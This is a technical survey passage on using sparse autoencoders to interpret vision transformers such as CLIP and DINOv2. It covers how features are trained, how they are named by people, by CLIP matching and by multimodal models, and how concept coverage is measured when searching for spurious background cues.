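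Two other variants change the dictionary instead. A Matryoshka SAE contains several dictionaries nested inside one another. For example, the first 500 features have to rebuild the activation on their own, then the first 2,000, then all 6,144, and the loss adds up all three errors. The first 500 features therefore tend to represent general concepts such as "water", and later ones add detail. In an ordinary SAE, a large dictionary can replace the general feature with many narrow ones.

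In an ordinary SAE, the directions can point anywhere in activation space, and small changes to the training data can produce a very different dictionary, as *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports from tests on four vision models. To make the dictionary more stable, the paper proposes an archetypal SAE, which restricts each direction to a weighted average of real activations, with positive weights that add up to one. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to DINOv2, a larger successor to DINO. The researchers grouped the activations from 1.4 million images into 128,000 clusters and built all their directions from the cluster centres.

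Two comparisons found only small differences in performance between kinds of SAE. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds on 600,000 output vectors from each of four models that link images and text. With the same number of active features, BatchTopK rebuilt the vectors slightly better than TopK and JumpReLU. TopK and BatchTopK also needed less tuning. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) found little difference between ReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs when classifiers were trained on their features. Neither comparison measured whether people could understand the features, so one kind could still produce features that are much easier to understand.

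### Is this different from older methods?

Principal component analysis (PCA) also describes activations with directions. It finds the direction along which they vary most, then the one at a right angle to it along which they vary most, and so on. Neuhaus and colleagues used such directions to find their ImageNet cues, one class at a time. But PCA can't produce more directions than there are neurons, and describing almost any token requires all of them. In the two-neuron example, PCA would return two directions for three concepts.

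K-means clustering assigns each token to exactly one group. Patches that show both a webbed foot and water would need a separate group from those that show only one of the two. Ten properties that can each be present or absent would require 1,024 groups, while an SAE could describe the same patches with ten features.

The closest relative of an SAE is classical sparse coding, which Papadimitriou and colleagues trace to models of how the brain processes sensory input. Both aim to represent each input with a few active entries from a large dictionary, but sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for each input. An SAE runs the encoder once instead, which is much faster but less exact. In the two-neuron example, suppose the encoder's rows are the same as the decoder's directions and the biases are zero. The token (1.5, −0.87) then scores 1.5 for "webbed foot" and zero for "open water",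 because the two concepts interfere. The SAE would miss the water, while sparse coding could find the correct strengths of 2 and 1. Interference is weaker in 768 dimensions but still occurs.

Papadimitriou and colleagues found that SAEs reconstruct activations better than semi-non-negative matrix factorisation, a traditional way of learning a dictionary, at the same sparsity. *Archetypal SAE* reports a similar advantage in reconstruction, but the traditional methods in its tests gave more consistent dictionaries.

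### CLS token or patches?

Olson and colleagues trained their SAEs on CLS tokens, which provide one vector per image. The features therefore describe the whole image, and finding the region that activated a feature requires a separate heat map. Stevens and colleagues used patch tokens. ImageNet's 1.2 million training images contain about 235 million patches, and they trained each SAE on 100 million patch activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained their PatchSAE on the CLS token and all 196 patch tokens of each image.

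Patch activations help to find spurious cues, because a feature that is active on the lake but not on the duck is easier to recognise as background. But an active "water" feature on a patch shows only that the model represents water there. The prediction depends on that feature only if a later layer moves the information to the CLS token.

Some ViTs also have register tokens, extra vectors that belong to no patch and can store information about the whole image. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in a blog post also titled *Into the Rabbit Hull*, report that hundreds of features in their DINOv2 dictionary were active only on register tokens, compared with one for the CLS token. The register features responded to lighting, motion blur, artistic style and the distortion of wide-angle lenses. Any of these could be a spurious cue, for example if one hospital's scanner produces blurrier images. An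 SAE trained only on patches could easily miss them.

### Which layer, and which images?

*VisualScratchpad* (2026) applied the PatchSAE method to six of the 24 layers of CLIP's ViT-Large. Features in early layers responded to colours and simple textures, those in middle layers to objects, and those in late layers to whole scenes. For its case studies, it used a layer about three quarters of the way through, where features matched objects best. Stevens et al. and Lim et al. both chose the second-to-last layer of a ViT-B.

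Olson and colleagues trained an SAE on the CLS token at each layer of a 40-layer DINOv2. They found little feature activation in the early layers, presumably because the CLS token still contains little information there. At layer 24, most features responded either to one ImageNet class or to many unrelated ones. At layer 36, 90 features each responded to all the classes in a broader category, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments, and to no others.

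The best layer for detecting a feature can also change during the ViT's training. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the CLS tokens of every layer at many points during training. They found that features tended to move between layers early on, more often toward the input than away from it, and that deeper layers settled first. Searching a single layer could therefore miss spurious cues that are easier to detect elsewhere. For example, a blue-green texture and a lake scene might both lead the ViT to predict "waterbird", but they may be easiest to detect at opposite ends of the network.

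The training images also limit which features an SAE learns. It learns a feature only if the feature lowers the average loss on those images, so an SAE trained on ordinary photographs is unlikely to have a feature for the letters stamped on chest X-rays. Most of these studies used ImageNet, but *Inside the Visual Mind* trains its SAE on a set of probing images collected for the purpose and then matches the features to words. Lim and colleagues tested PatchSAE on datasets it was not trained on. Features usually responded to the same concept in the new images if it was present, and otherwise had low activations or responded to images with nothing obvious in common.

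Papadimitriou and colleagues varied the mixture of images and text in the training data. The number of features for each type of input changed with the mixture, but the features with the highest average activation stayed much the same. In one of their dictionaries, 512 of the 4,096 features accounted for about 99% of the total activation. Rare concepts share the remaining 1%, which is a problem when the spurious cue is a watermark on a few hundred images.

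### From patch activations to a map

Lim and colleagues show where a feature is active by multiplying each patch of the picture by the feature's activation on that patch. Patches with high activation stay bright and the rest go dark. The result looks like a heat map, but each feature has its own. A single heat map could not separate feather colour from water on the mallard's lower breast, whereas an SAE can in principle produce one map for each.

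They also need a single number per image, so that they can find the images and classes in which a feature matters. They count the patches on which its activation exceeds a small threshold $\tau$:

$$a_s = \sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\big[f_{j,s} > \tau\big]$$

Here $f_{j,s}$ is the activation of feature $s$ on token $j$, and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. A lake that covers 110 patches contributes 110 to the count for "water", while a watermark on two patches contributes at most 2, however strongly its feature responds. The count therefore favours large backgrounds, whereas Kang and colleagues' method of removing one patch at a time favours small marks.

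Lim and colleagues examined how often and how strongly features were active, and in how many ImageNet classes. Many features that were rarely and weakly active across a wide range of classes had no recognisable meaning. Features that were active often and strongly were easier to understand. Some belonged to one class and others to a style shared by many classes, and one responded to the printed word "milk". Two pictures of hens both activated a "hen" feature on the bird, while features for "yellow" and "net" were active in only one picture each. Finding spurious cues requires this kind of separation between object and surroundings, although the researchers picked these three features from the ten most active in each picture because they were interpretable.

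### How large should the dictionary be?

A larger dictionary can usually reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active features, because its directions can be more specific. A dictionary with one direction for every training token would reconstruct each token perfectly from a single feature, but its features wouldn't show which concepts the tokens share. Even a much smaller dictionary may split "water" into "rippled water", "water with reeds" and "water at dusk", and anyone who wants to switch off the cue has to find all of them. If the dictionary is too small, unrelated concepts may have to share a feature.

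The number of active features involves a similar trade-off, since allowing more of them improves the reconstruction but gives a longer list to read. Fel and colleagues allowed an average of eight per token, and their reconstruction captured over 88% of the variation in the activations. The features don't capture the other 12% or so, which could be important.

The main studies made quite different choices.

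| Study | Model | Tokens | Layer | Features | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevens and colleagues | CLIP and DINOv2, ViT-B | Patches | 11 of 12 | 24,576 | L1 penalty |
| Lim and colleagues | CLIP, ViT-B/16 | CLS and patches | 11 of 12 | 49,152 | L1 penalty |
| Olson and colleagues | DINOv2 (also CLIP and a ResNet) | CLS | All 40 in DINOv2 | 8 to 32 times the vector length | ReLU, TopK, Gated |
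| Fel and colleagues | DINOv2, ViT-B | CLS, registers and patches | Model output | 32,000 | BatchTopK, average of 8 |

Training a classifier on the features instead of the original activations is one way to check whether a decomposition has lost anything important. When Olson and colleagues did this for ImageNet, accuracy rose slightly, from 83.2% to 83.8% for DINOv2 and from 79.7% to 81.9% for CLIP, perhaps because the classifier had at least eight times as many inputs. On drawings, paintings and sculptures of the same classes, DINOv2's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 66.3%. The SAE was trained on photographs and apparently lost some of the information in DINOv2's activations about other styles.

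### CLIP and DINOv2 compared

Stevens and colleagues used SAEs to test whether learning from captions gives a model different concepts. They found a CLIP feature that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina. Another CLIP feature responded to car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. They then looked for the closest matches in DINOv2, which is trained without captions. The candidate for "Brazil" was active on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were lamps. The candidate for "crash" did not respond to some of the crash examples.

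They conclude that captions teach CLIP abstract and cultural concepts that DINOv2 lacks. The examples are striking, but the researchers chose them by hand and did not count how many features of each kind the two dictionaries contain. A concept can also be present in a model without having its own feature in a particular SAE. CLIP and DINOv2 learned from different images, so captions may not be the only reason for the difference.

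The study's other experiments are more relevant to spurious cues because they change features and measure the effect on the output. The researchers encode the patches, alter one feature, decode the result, add back the part the SAE failed to reconstruct, and run the rest of the ViT. When they suppressed a "blue feathers" feature in a picture of a blue jay, the prediction of a classifier trained on CLIP's output changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a "yellow feathers" feature changed the prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird. In DINOv2, suppressing "sand" across a whole picture changed the labels of the sandy patches to "earth" and "water" and barely changed the rest.

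These edits provide evidence that heat maps can't provide, namely that the features influence the predictions. However, Stevens and colleagues show individual pictures and don't report how often an edit has the expected effect, or how often suppressing an unrelated feature would also change the prediction.

### What changes when CLIP learns a new task?

Researchers often adapt CLIP to a new dataset by adding a few trainable tokens and leaving its weights fixed. Lim and colleagues tested whether this gives the model new concepts or changes how it uses the old ones. They compared the PatchSAE features that were active before and after adaptation with MaPLe, a method that adds such tokens to both the image and text models.

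The activations changed only slightly. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from new connections between existing features and the classes of the task. If the same is true of Waterbirds, adapting CLIP to it would strengthen the link between CLIP's existing "water" feature and the answer "waterbird", rather than create a new "water" feature. Looking for features that appear during training would then miss the problem.

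The SAE had learned its dictionary from the original CLIP, so it could describe the adapted model only in terms of the original directions. Any new direction would mostly have ended up in the reconstruction error.

Until recently, a study like this required a lot of custom code. Open-source software can now record activations at each layer of many image and video transformers and train SAEs on them, which makes it easier to repeat an analysis on another model.

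### Features that are active everywhere except on the object

Fel and colleagues trained linear probes to classify images, label each patch and estimate depth, then calculated how much each of their 32,000 DINOv2 features contributed to each task. Classification used a wide range of features. The 50 most important features for labelling patches all followed the outlines of objects, and those for depth responded to perspective lines, shadows or changes in texture.

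For many ImageNet classes, the most important features included one that was active on the object and another that was active almost everywhere else. For a picture of a rabbit, a map of the second feature would highlight the grass and the sky but not the rabbit. When the researchers masked the rabbit, the activation in the background disappeared, so the feature didn't depend on the background alone. They call these "Elsewhere" features and suggest that they represent something like "there is a rabbit, but not here". They also mention that the model may instead be spreading its evidence for the rabbit over the surrounding patches.

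Under either interpretation, a map can be misleading about a spurious cue. If an "Elsewhere" feature lights up on the grass in every rabbit picture and matters for the answer "rabbit", a reader would naturally conclude that the model relies on grass. Switching the feature off would then remove real evidence of the rabbit. The masking test helps tell the two kinds of feature apart, because a grass feature should stay active when the rabbit is gone. The opposite test is to show the rabbit on a different background, where a grass feature should become inactive and an "Elsewhere" feature should stay active.

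### Are concepts really directions?

Fel and colleagues started from the linear representation hypothesis, but their dictionary did not fit it very well. If a model represents as many concepts as possible with little interference, its directions should be spread out evenly. Most of the 32,000 directions were nearly perpendicular, but more pairs were similar than in a random set, and the dictionary as a whole was concentrated in relatively few dimensions. Some pairs pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. Three features that represented position in the image were active on a very large share of tokens, so they were not sparse.

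Part of this may come from the method. An archetypal SAE has to build its directions from real activations, and if those fill only part of the space, the directions will be more alike than random ones. But the researchers also examined the activations without an SAE and found that the patches of a single image formed smooth, low-dimensional shapes even after position information was removed.

They propose an alternative, the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. In this view, a token is a sum of several mixtures, and each mixture is a weighted average of a few landmarks. A patch of rabbit might combine a point close to "rabbit" among the animals, one close to "brown" among the colours and one close to "fluffy" among the textures. Attention produces sums of this kind, because each layer adds up the weighted averages from its heads:

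$$y = \sum_{h} W_h \sum_{i} \alpha_{h,i}\, v_{h,i}, \qquad \alpha_{h,i} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i} \alpha_{h,i} = 1$$

Here $v_{h,i}$ is the value vector of token $i$ in head $h$, $\alpha_{h,i}$ is its attention weight, and $W_h$ is the matrix that converts the head's output to the length of the token vector.

Whether "water" is a direction or a landmark affects how far a researcher can edit it. A researcher can always add more of a direction, but can move a token toward a landmark only until the token reaches it. Pushing further produces an activation unlike any that the model normally computes. Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why large edits to SAE features often stop working or have the opposite effect.

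The formula holds for every ViT, so it shows that attention can produce such mixtures, but it doesn't show that the model's concepts are landmarks. The residual stream also contains the MLPs' outputs. The experimental support is an early result that about ten landmarks per image reconstruct its patches as well as the SAE does, along with some grouping among the mixture weights. Fel and colleagues present the idea as a working hypothesis. They also prove that the same activations can generally be split into such mixtures in more than one way, so even if the hypothesis is right, the final layer's activations would not be enough to find the landmarks the model uses.

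## How do features get names, and can naming be automated?

An SAE gives each feature a number but no name. To name a feature, researchers usually run a large set of images through the ViT and the SAE, pick the five or ten on which the feature is most active, and ask a person what those images have in common. If the SAE works on patches, the person also sees which patches activate the feature. The person's answer becomes the label, such as "feathers" for feature 812.

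*Inside the Visual Mind* criticises this practice as subjective and not scalable. One person may write "bird", another "wing" and a third "something white against blue", and the procedure has no way to choose between them. The scaling problem can be estimated from *INSIGHT*, in which Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) paid online workers 10 cents to look at a feature's five most active images and write a one- or two-word name, which they expected to take 15 seconds. At that rate, one person would need about 205 hours to name the 49,152 features in Lim and colleagues' SAE, which covers one layer of one model. With five people per feature, as in the *INSIGHT* study, the work would take over 1,000 hours and cost about $25,000.

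### Gull or sea?

A more serious problem is that several names may fit the images equally well. If the nine images that activate a feature most strongly all show a gull over the sea, the feature may respond to gulls, to the sea or only to the two together.

The Waterbirds training set shows how little nine such images prove. In that set, 95% of waterbirds are on water, and 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds. Imagine one feature that responds to any waterbird and another that responds to any water, and suppose the top images are a random sample of those with the right property. The probability that all nine show a waterbird on water is then

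$$0.95^9 \approx 0.63 \ \text{ for the waterbird feature}, \qquad 0.85^9 \approx 0.23 \ \text{ for the water feature}$$

The images favour "waterbird" by less than three to one, so a person who chooses that name will fairly often be wrong.

This kind of mistake is especially harmful in a search for spurious cues. Someone who names a water feature "waterbird" confuses the background with the bird, just as the classifier does. An analysis will then show that the classifier relies on "waterbird" to recognise waterbirds, and nobody will see a reason to worry.

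### The most active patch may not be the cause

The active patches alone may not show what a feature should be named, because attention has moved information between tokens by the later layers. Even if a feature is active on the gull and inactive on the waves, something elsewhere in the picture may have activated it, so "gull" may be the wrong name.

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) trace a feature's activation backward through the SAE's encoder and the ViT, using a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention. This gives each patch of the input image a share of the activation. A feature they called "despair" was most active on a patch of background floor, but the largest shares of its activation went to spilled pills elsewhere in the image. The feature was active only when pills appeared together with a frowning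 face.

To test the method, the researchers started with a blank image and added patches from the original, beginning with those that had the largest shares. The feature's activation recovered faster than when they began with the most active patches. They did this for many layers of a CLIP ViT-L/14 and found a small advantage even for features whose active patches matched their meaning. But a mostly blank image is unlike anything in CLIP's training data, so the advantage may differ on ordinary pictures.

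Han and colleagues also checked 100 features per layer by hand. Features whose most active patches were in the wrong place were rare before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, at about 14%. The most active patches are therefore usually a good guide, but less so in the late layers that many SAE studies use. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their count is subjective.

For the gull, this method could show whether the activation came from the bird or the water, but not whether the feature responds to the water's colour or its ripples. A person would still have to choose the name.

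### Matching features to a word list

CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2023, uses CLIP instead of a person to name features. Given a set of probing images and a list of words, CLIP scores how well each image matches each word, which gives every word a column of scores. The feature's activations on the same images form another column, and the feature gets the word whose column is most similar. Here is a made-up example with four images.

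| Image | Feature activation | CLIP score for "gull" | CLIP score for "sea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull over the sea | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gull in a car park | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty sea | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Pigeon in a car park | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we use correlation to measure similarity, "sea" scores 1 and "gull" scores 0, so the feature gets the right name. With only the first and last images, both words would score 1 and the choice would be arbitrary. Inactive images provide evidence that a person looking only at the top images would miss, but the method still needs pictures of gulls without the sea and of the sea without gulls. The word list must also include "sea", or the feature will get the next best match, such as "beach" or "ship".

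ViSAE, the toolbox that *Inside the Visual Mind* presents, also uses a fixed vocabulary, which its developers compiled along with the probing images. It works in three steps:

1. Train an SAE on the ViT's activations for the probing images.
2. Use CLIP to match each feature to an entry in the vocabulary, and store the matches.
3. For a new image, encode the activations with the SAE and look up the names of the active features.

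The matching happens only once, so reading a new image takes little computation. For a picture of a school bus, the entries include "yellow" and "green" in the early layers, "vehicle" and "lights" further on, and "stop sign", "bus" and "school" near the end.

Another example is a waterbird from Waterbirds that the model classified as a landbird. The strongest entries are "bird" (7.09), "water" (3.90), "tree" (2.53) and "rock" (2.46). The second place of "water" is surprising, because the example is meant to illustrate waterbirds on land. There may be some water in the picture, or the feature named "water" may partly respond to waterbirds. The look-up can't distinguish these explanations, because it returns the same name in both cases.

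Another option is to borrow names from a language model. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) interprets image patches through an SAE trained on a language model's activations. One of its features, "terms and concepts related to birds", is active on patches that show birds. According to the paper, a rare visual concept may activate only a broader, less precise feature. A label as broad as the one for birds would fit both a gull and a sparrow, so it would be of little use for finding out how a model tells waterbirds from landbirds.

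### Comparing directions with words

Wittenmayer and colleagues match features to words without using any probing images. Their SAE, Insight, works on patch vectors in the space where CLIP compares pictures with text. A feature's direction can therefore be compared with the vector of a word:

$$\text{name of feature } i = \arg\max_{v}\ \cos\big(d_i + b,\ T(v)\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $b$ is the decoder's bias, and $T(v)$ is CLIP's text vector for the word $v$. The cosine is highest when the two vectors point the same way.

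Insight is a Matryoshka SAE, in which later features add detail to earlier ones, which can make the later ones hard to name. The direction for "leatherback turtle" may contain only what distinguishes this species from other turtles, and that might not resemble any word. The researchers therefore add the directions of more general "parent" features to a feature's own direction before looking for a name. One feature counts as a parent of another if it is active on the patches that account for at least 75% of the other's total activation.

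The researchers compare patches rather than whole images, so "field" should not become a parent of "cow" just because cows stand in fields. This works only if each patch's vector mostly contains information about that patch. If the vectors for gull patches also contain information about the surrounding water, "sea" could become a parent of "gull" and make its name less accurate.

To make features follow objects more closely, Insight averages each patch vector with those of similar patches, using a small extra layer that imitates the patch similarities DINO computes. The researchers tested this on PartImageNet, a dataset of object parts that people had outlined and labelled. For each outlined region, they took the feature whose active area overlapped with it best. The overlap averaged 44.3% of the two areas combined, compared with 32.2% for PatchSAE. Insight's lead was smaller, at 15.3% to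 13.1%, when the same feature had to match the same part across many images.

These figures measure where the features are active, not how accurate their names are. To test the names, the researchers compared Insight's names with those the online workers wrote. The workers' names were closer in meaning to Insight's names than to names drawn at random, and the difference was highly significant. However, this is a weak test, because even "sea", a wrong name for a gull feature, would be closer in meaning to "gull" than most random words are. Wittenmayer and colleagues acknowledge that some names still reflect spurious correlations.

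### Descriptions from multimodal language models

A multimodal language model, which accepts both images and text, can describe a feature in free-form text. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*. They showed GPT-4.1 up to 24 images that activated a feature and the same number that did not, and asked for the one visual pattern that separated the two groups.

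They then asked GPT-4.1 to decide which of up to 200 new images the label applied to. The feature was active in half of these images. They call the agreement between GPT-4.1's decisions and the feature's activity Semantic Label Quality (SLQ). They mostly report it as an F1 score, which combines the share of images matching the label that activate the feature and the share of images activating the feature that match the label. Random guessing scores about 50%.

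The study used SAEs trained on CLS tokens for three kinds of images: computer-generated faces, tissue slides and satellite photographs. For the two real-world datasets, the images that activated a feature most strongly were poor guides to naming it. Labels based on them scored 63.6% for tissue and 65.0% for satellite images. The scores rose to 69.9% and 71.2% when the researchers instead drew images at random from those above the 40th or 50th percentile of activation. Images with extreme activations are often unusual. A feature for weakly stained tissue, for example, may be most active on an empty slide. When the images are very similar, it is also harder to tell which of their shared properties matters.

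The choice of inactive images mattered too. To control how they differed from the active images, the researchers created synthetic counterfactuals. They shifted an image's CLS vector up and down along the feature's direction and used a diffusion model to generate a picture from each result. Ideally, the two pictures differ only in the concept the feature represents.

| Images shown for contrast | Faces | Tissue slides | Satellite images |
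|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Random inactive images | 65.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Synthetic counterfactuals | 67.2% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

Counterfactuals improved the labels for faces, where a concept is often something like glasses that can be removed without changing anything else, but made them worse for the other datasets. Meissen and colleagues point out that it is unclear what the counterfactual of "open water" would be. This is a problem for work on spurious cues because backgrounds often lack a clear counterfactual.

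The researchers also tried the method on 14 known facial attributes, using linear probes instead of SAE features. The generated labels scored 85.2%, almost as high as the true names at 88.2%. But some labels were wrong. "Red lipstick" became "Dark/Black Lipstick", and "dark hair" became "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)". SAE features were harder to label. For 281 of the 512 features in the face SAE, no label scored above 75%, whether it was generated from random images or counterfactuals.

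Automatic labels can still draw attention to possible spurious cues. One feature for tissue slides was labelled "Blurred tissue architecture", with a score of 0.95, and the researchers identified it as a dataset artefact. If blur were more common in slides from sick patients, a classifier could learn to rely on it.

### Why can a wrong label score well?

Meissen and colleagues show that SLQ can't rule out a label for something that merely accompanies the true concept. Suppose a feature tracks its true concept with precision and recall of $\varphi$. Suppose also that the wrong label applies to a share $c$ of the images with the true concept, and that the true concept is present in the same share of the images that fit the label. If the two sources of error are independent, then approximately

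$$\text{precision} = \text{recall} = c \cdot \varphi, \qquad \text{so} \qquad F_1 = c \cdot \varphi$$

If $c$ is 0.9, a feature that detects the sea perfectly but is labeled "gull" scores 0.9. A correctly labeled gull feature that detects gulls imperfectly could get the same score.

A label's score can depend heavily on the images used to test it, as Waterbirds shows. Suppose a feature is active on every water background and on nothing else, but is wrongly labelled "waterbird", and the judge scoring the label always recognises waterbirds. In the training set, 85% of images with water backgrounds show waterbirds, and 98% of those without show landbirds. On a sample split evenly between the two backgrounds, the label would therefore agree with the feature about 92% of the time. In the test set, where bird type is independent of background, agreement would fall to 50%, the level expected by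 chance. Scoring labels on images with the same correlations as the training data can thus hide labels that mistake a spurious cue for the class it accompanies.

### Changing a feature and looking at the result

Instead of comparing existing images, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, change a feature and turn the result back into a picture. For a patch with activation vector $h$, they calculate

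$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z_k\, w_k$$

where $z_k$ is the feature's activation on the patch, $w_k$ is its direction and $\gamma$ sets the new strength. A value of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the feature and 2 doubles it. They edit only the patches where the feature is most active, run the rest of the ViT and use a separate decoder to draw an image from the patch tokens.

In one case, the images that most activated a feature suggested that it was related to pale tail feathers, but it could also have represented the tail's position or a bird in flight. Strengthening the feature turned the tail white, which suggests that it represents colour.

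To test whether such pictures help more generally, the researchers gave GPT-5.6-Terra, a multimodal model, different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked it to predict which of two new images would activate the feature more strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. Each test used 1,000 features, with five pairs of similar images per feature. The table shows the accuracy on features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. NABirds and CUB contain images of birds, and Cars contains images of cars.

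| Evidence about the feature | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Most active images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Most active images and edited pictures | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Most and least active images | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| Most and least active images and edited pictures | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

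When the model already had both kinds of real images, adding edited images raised accuracy by one to two percentage points on the first three datasets and lowered it slightly on ImageNet. Adding images on which the feature was inactive helped much more. The descriptions gave the worst results, even though the same model had written them from the images that activated the feature most. On CUB, which supplied the birds for Waterbirds, accuracy with them was only 59%. Much of what a feature represents seems to be lost when a model describes it in a short text.

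The test also leaves out the features that matter most for background cues. Gu and colleagues excluded every feature with more than 20% of its activation on the background, so a feature for water would rarely have qualified.

The edits changed the feature in the intended direction in 87.0% of cases for CLS features, but only 64.4% for patch features. The decoder can't draw a picture from the CLS token, so the researchers edited each CLS feature indirectly, by identifying the patch features that influenced it and changing many of them together. The decoder may also introduce errors. For example, if its training images mostly showed gulls over the sea, strengthening a "gull" feature might produce more waves.

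### Searching for features by name

Someone who already suspects a cue can search for features that match its name. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, developed such a search for SDXL, a diffusion model that generates images with a convolutional network rather than a ViT.

To find features for "gull", the method would generate pictures from prompts such as "a gull in the jungle" and use a segmentation model to mark the patches that show the bird. It would then compare these patches with those of other objects and score each feature $i$:

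$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(\text{gull})}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{gull})} - \frac{\mu_i(\text{other})}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{other})}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the feature's average activation on the marked patches. A feature that supplies 6% of the total activation on gulls and 1% on other objects scores 0.05. Patches outside the marked regions don't count, so a jungle feature that is active behind the gull doesn't score higher for it.

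The search then looks for the shortest list of top-scoring features, up to 64, that lets a simple classifier distinguish gull patches from the rest of the same pictures. The classifier has to reach 95% of the accuracy it would have with all features. According to Baker, the search requires thousands of times less computation than some alternatives.

A search like this could be useful when a dictionary has split "water" into features such as "rippled water" and "water at dusk", because it returns a set of features rather than one. It may be less reliable in a ViT. Attention can spread information about the sea to the patches that show the gull, as it did with the pills and the floor, and a mask can't remove that information. Someone also has to name the cue first, so the search won't find one that nobody has thought of.

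### What if CLIP makes the same mistake?

Several of these methods assume that CLIP can reliably recognise a gull, but CLIP is itself sensitive to backgrounds. On Waterbirds, it recognised waterbirds much less reliably against land backgrounds than against water.

Suppose CLIP partly relies on water to recognise gulls. In the example with four images, its "gull" scores might then be 1 for the gull over the sea, 0.4 for the gull in the car park, 0.6 for the empty sea and 0 for the pigeon. The correlation between "gull" and the sea feature rises from 0 to 0.83. "Sea" still has a higher correlation, at 1, but if the word list doesn't contain it, the feature will probably be named "gull" despite the carefully chosen probing images.

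Insight's method uses no probing images that could reveal the problem. If CLIP learned the word "gull" mostly from captions of gulls over the sea, the word's vector may lie close to the direction for "sea". Wittenmayer and colleagues suspect that the remaining spurious names come from CLIP's joint training on images and text. When CLIP is also the model under study, the same confusion can affect both a feature and its name, so a close match between them is weak evidence that the name is right.

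Using a multimodal language model instead may not solve this, since many such models use CLIP or a similar network to process images. CLIP is also unreliable for finer distinctions. Gu and colleagues decided against evaluating their explanations with CLIP scores because CLIP may misidentify closely related species.

A more reliable check uses pictures whose contents a person has verified. If a feature is active for a picture of empty sea and inactive for one of a gull in a car park, "gull" is the wrong name, however high its CLIP matching score. But this check requires probing images that show the object without its usual background, or the background without the object, and a dataset with a strong spurious correlation contains very few of them.

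## What does concept coverage mean, and how is it measured?

"Concept coverage" can refer to whether the SAE has a feature for a concept, whether the images show the concept, or whether the word list contains the right word for it. Researchers need the images to check what a feature responds to and the word list to name it correctly, but neither helps if the SAE has no feature for the concept. Because all three share a name, it is easy to confuse a high figure for one with a high figure for another.

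Let $C$ be a list of concepts that someone wants to check. The three kinds of coverage are then:

$$\text{image coverage} = \frac{|\{c \in C : n_c \ge m\}|}{|C|}$$

$$\text{vocabulary coverage} = \frac{|C \cap V|}{|C|}$$

$$\text{dictionary coverage} = \frac{|\{c \in C : \max_i s_i(c) \ge \tau\}|}{|C|}$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary, $n_c$ is the number of probing images that show concept $c$, and $m$ is the smallest number that seems sufficient. The score $s_i(c)$ measures how well the activation of feature $i$ matches concept $c$ on labelled images, and $\tau$ is the lowest score that counts as a match.

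Suppose a classifier recognises waterbirds partly by buoys, reeds and wet sand. A researcher trains an SAE on a large collection of photographs and names its features with a smaller set of probing images. The researcher requires 50 images per concept and a match of at least 0.3.

| Concept | Probing images | In the vocabulary? | Best match in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webbed foot | 400 | Yes | 0.7 |
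| Open water | 2,000 | Yes | 0.8 |
| Buoy | 3 | Yes | 0.6 |
| Reeds | 300 | No | 0.6 |
| Wet sand | 250 | Yes | 0.1 |

All three kinds of coverage are 80%, yet the researcher misses all three spurious cues. The buoy feature is hardly ever active on the probing images, so its name is close to arbitrary, and the researcher needs more pictures of buoys. The reeds feature gets the nearest available name, perhaps "grass", because "reeds" is missing from the vocabulary and needs to be added. Wet sand has no feature to name, so the researcher needs a different SAE.

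If the researcher had trained the SAE on the probing images themselves, it would probably have no buoy feature either.

### ViSAE's images and vocabulary

*Inside the Visual Mind* trains ViSAE's SAE on the probing images, so the choice of images affects both its training and the probing. The probing suite has 64,000 images and a vocabulary of 16,000 concepts. The paper sorts these concepts into four levels, each modelled on a part of the human visual system.

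| Level | Examples | Brain region |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | "red", "lines", "dots" | Primary visual cortex |
| Intermediate | "wooden", "striped", "triangle" | Secondary visual cortex |
| Object | "dog", "wings", "grass" | Temporal lobe |
| Scene | "playing basketball", "leap", "above" | Parietal lobe |

The levels are useful even if a ViT works nothing like a brain, because features in early layers often respond to colours and textures, and a vocabulary of object names would mislabel all of those features. The "scene" level mostly covers actions and relations, while a background such as grass counts as an object.

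A single coverage figure can hide large differences between levels. *VIGOR* (2026), a benchmark for the visual reasoning of multimodal language models, uses the same four levels and outlines concepts in 1,000 images. Of its 31,433 outlined regions, 76% show objects and only 4% show textures, materials or shapes. If a list of concepts had similar proportions, a method could miss every texture, material and shape and still have 96% coverage.

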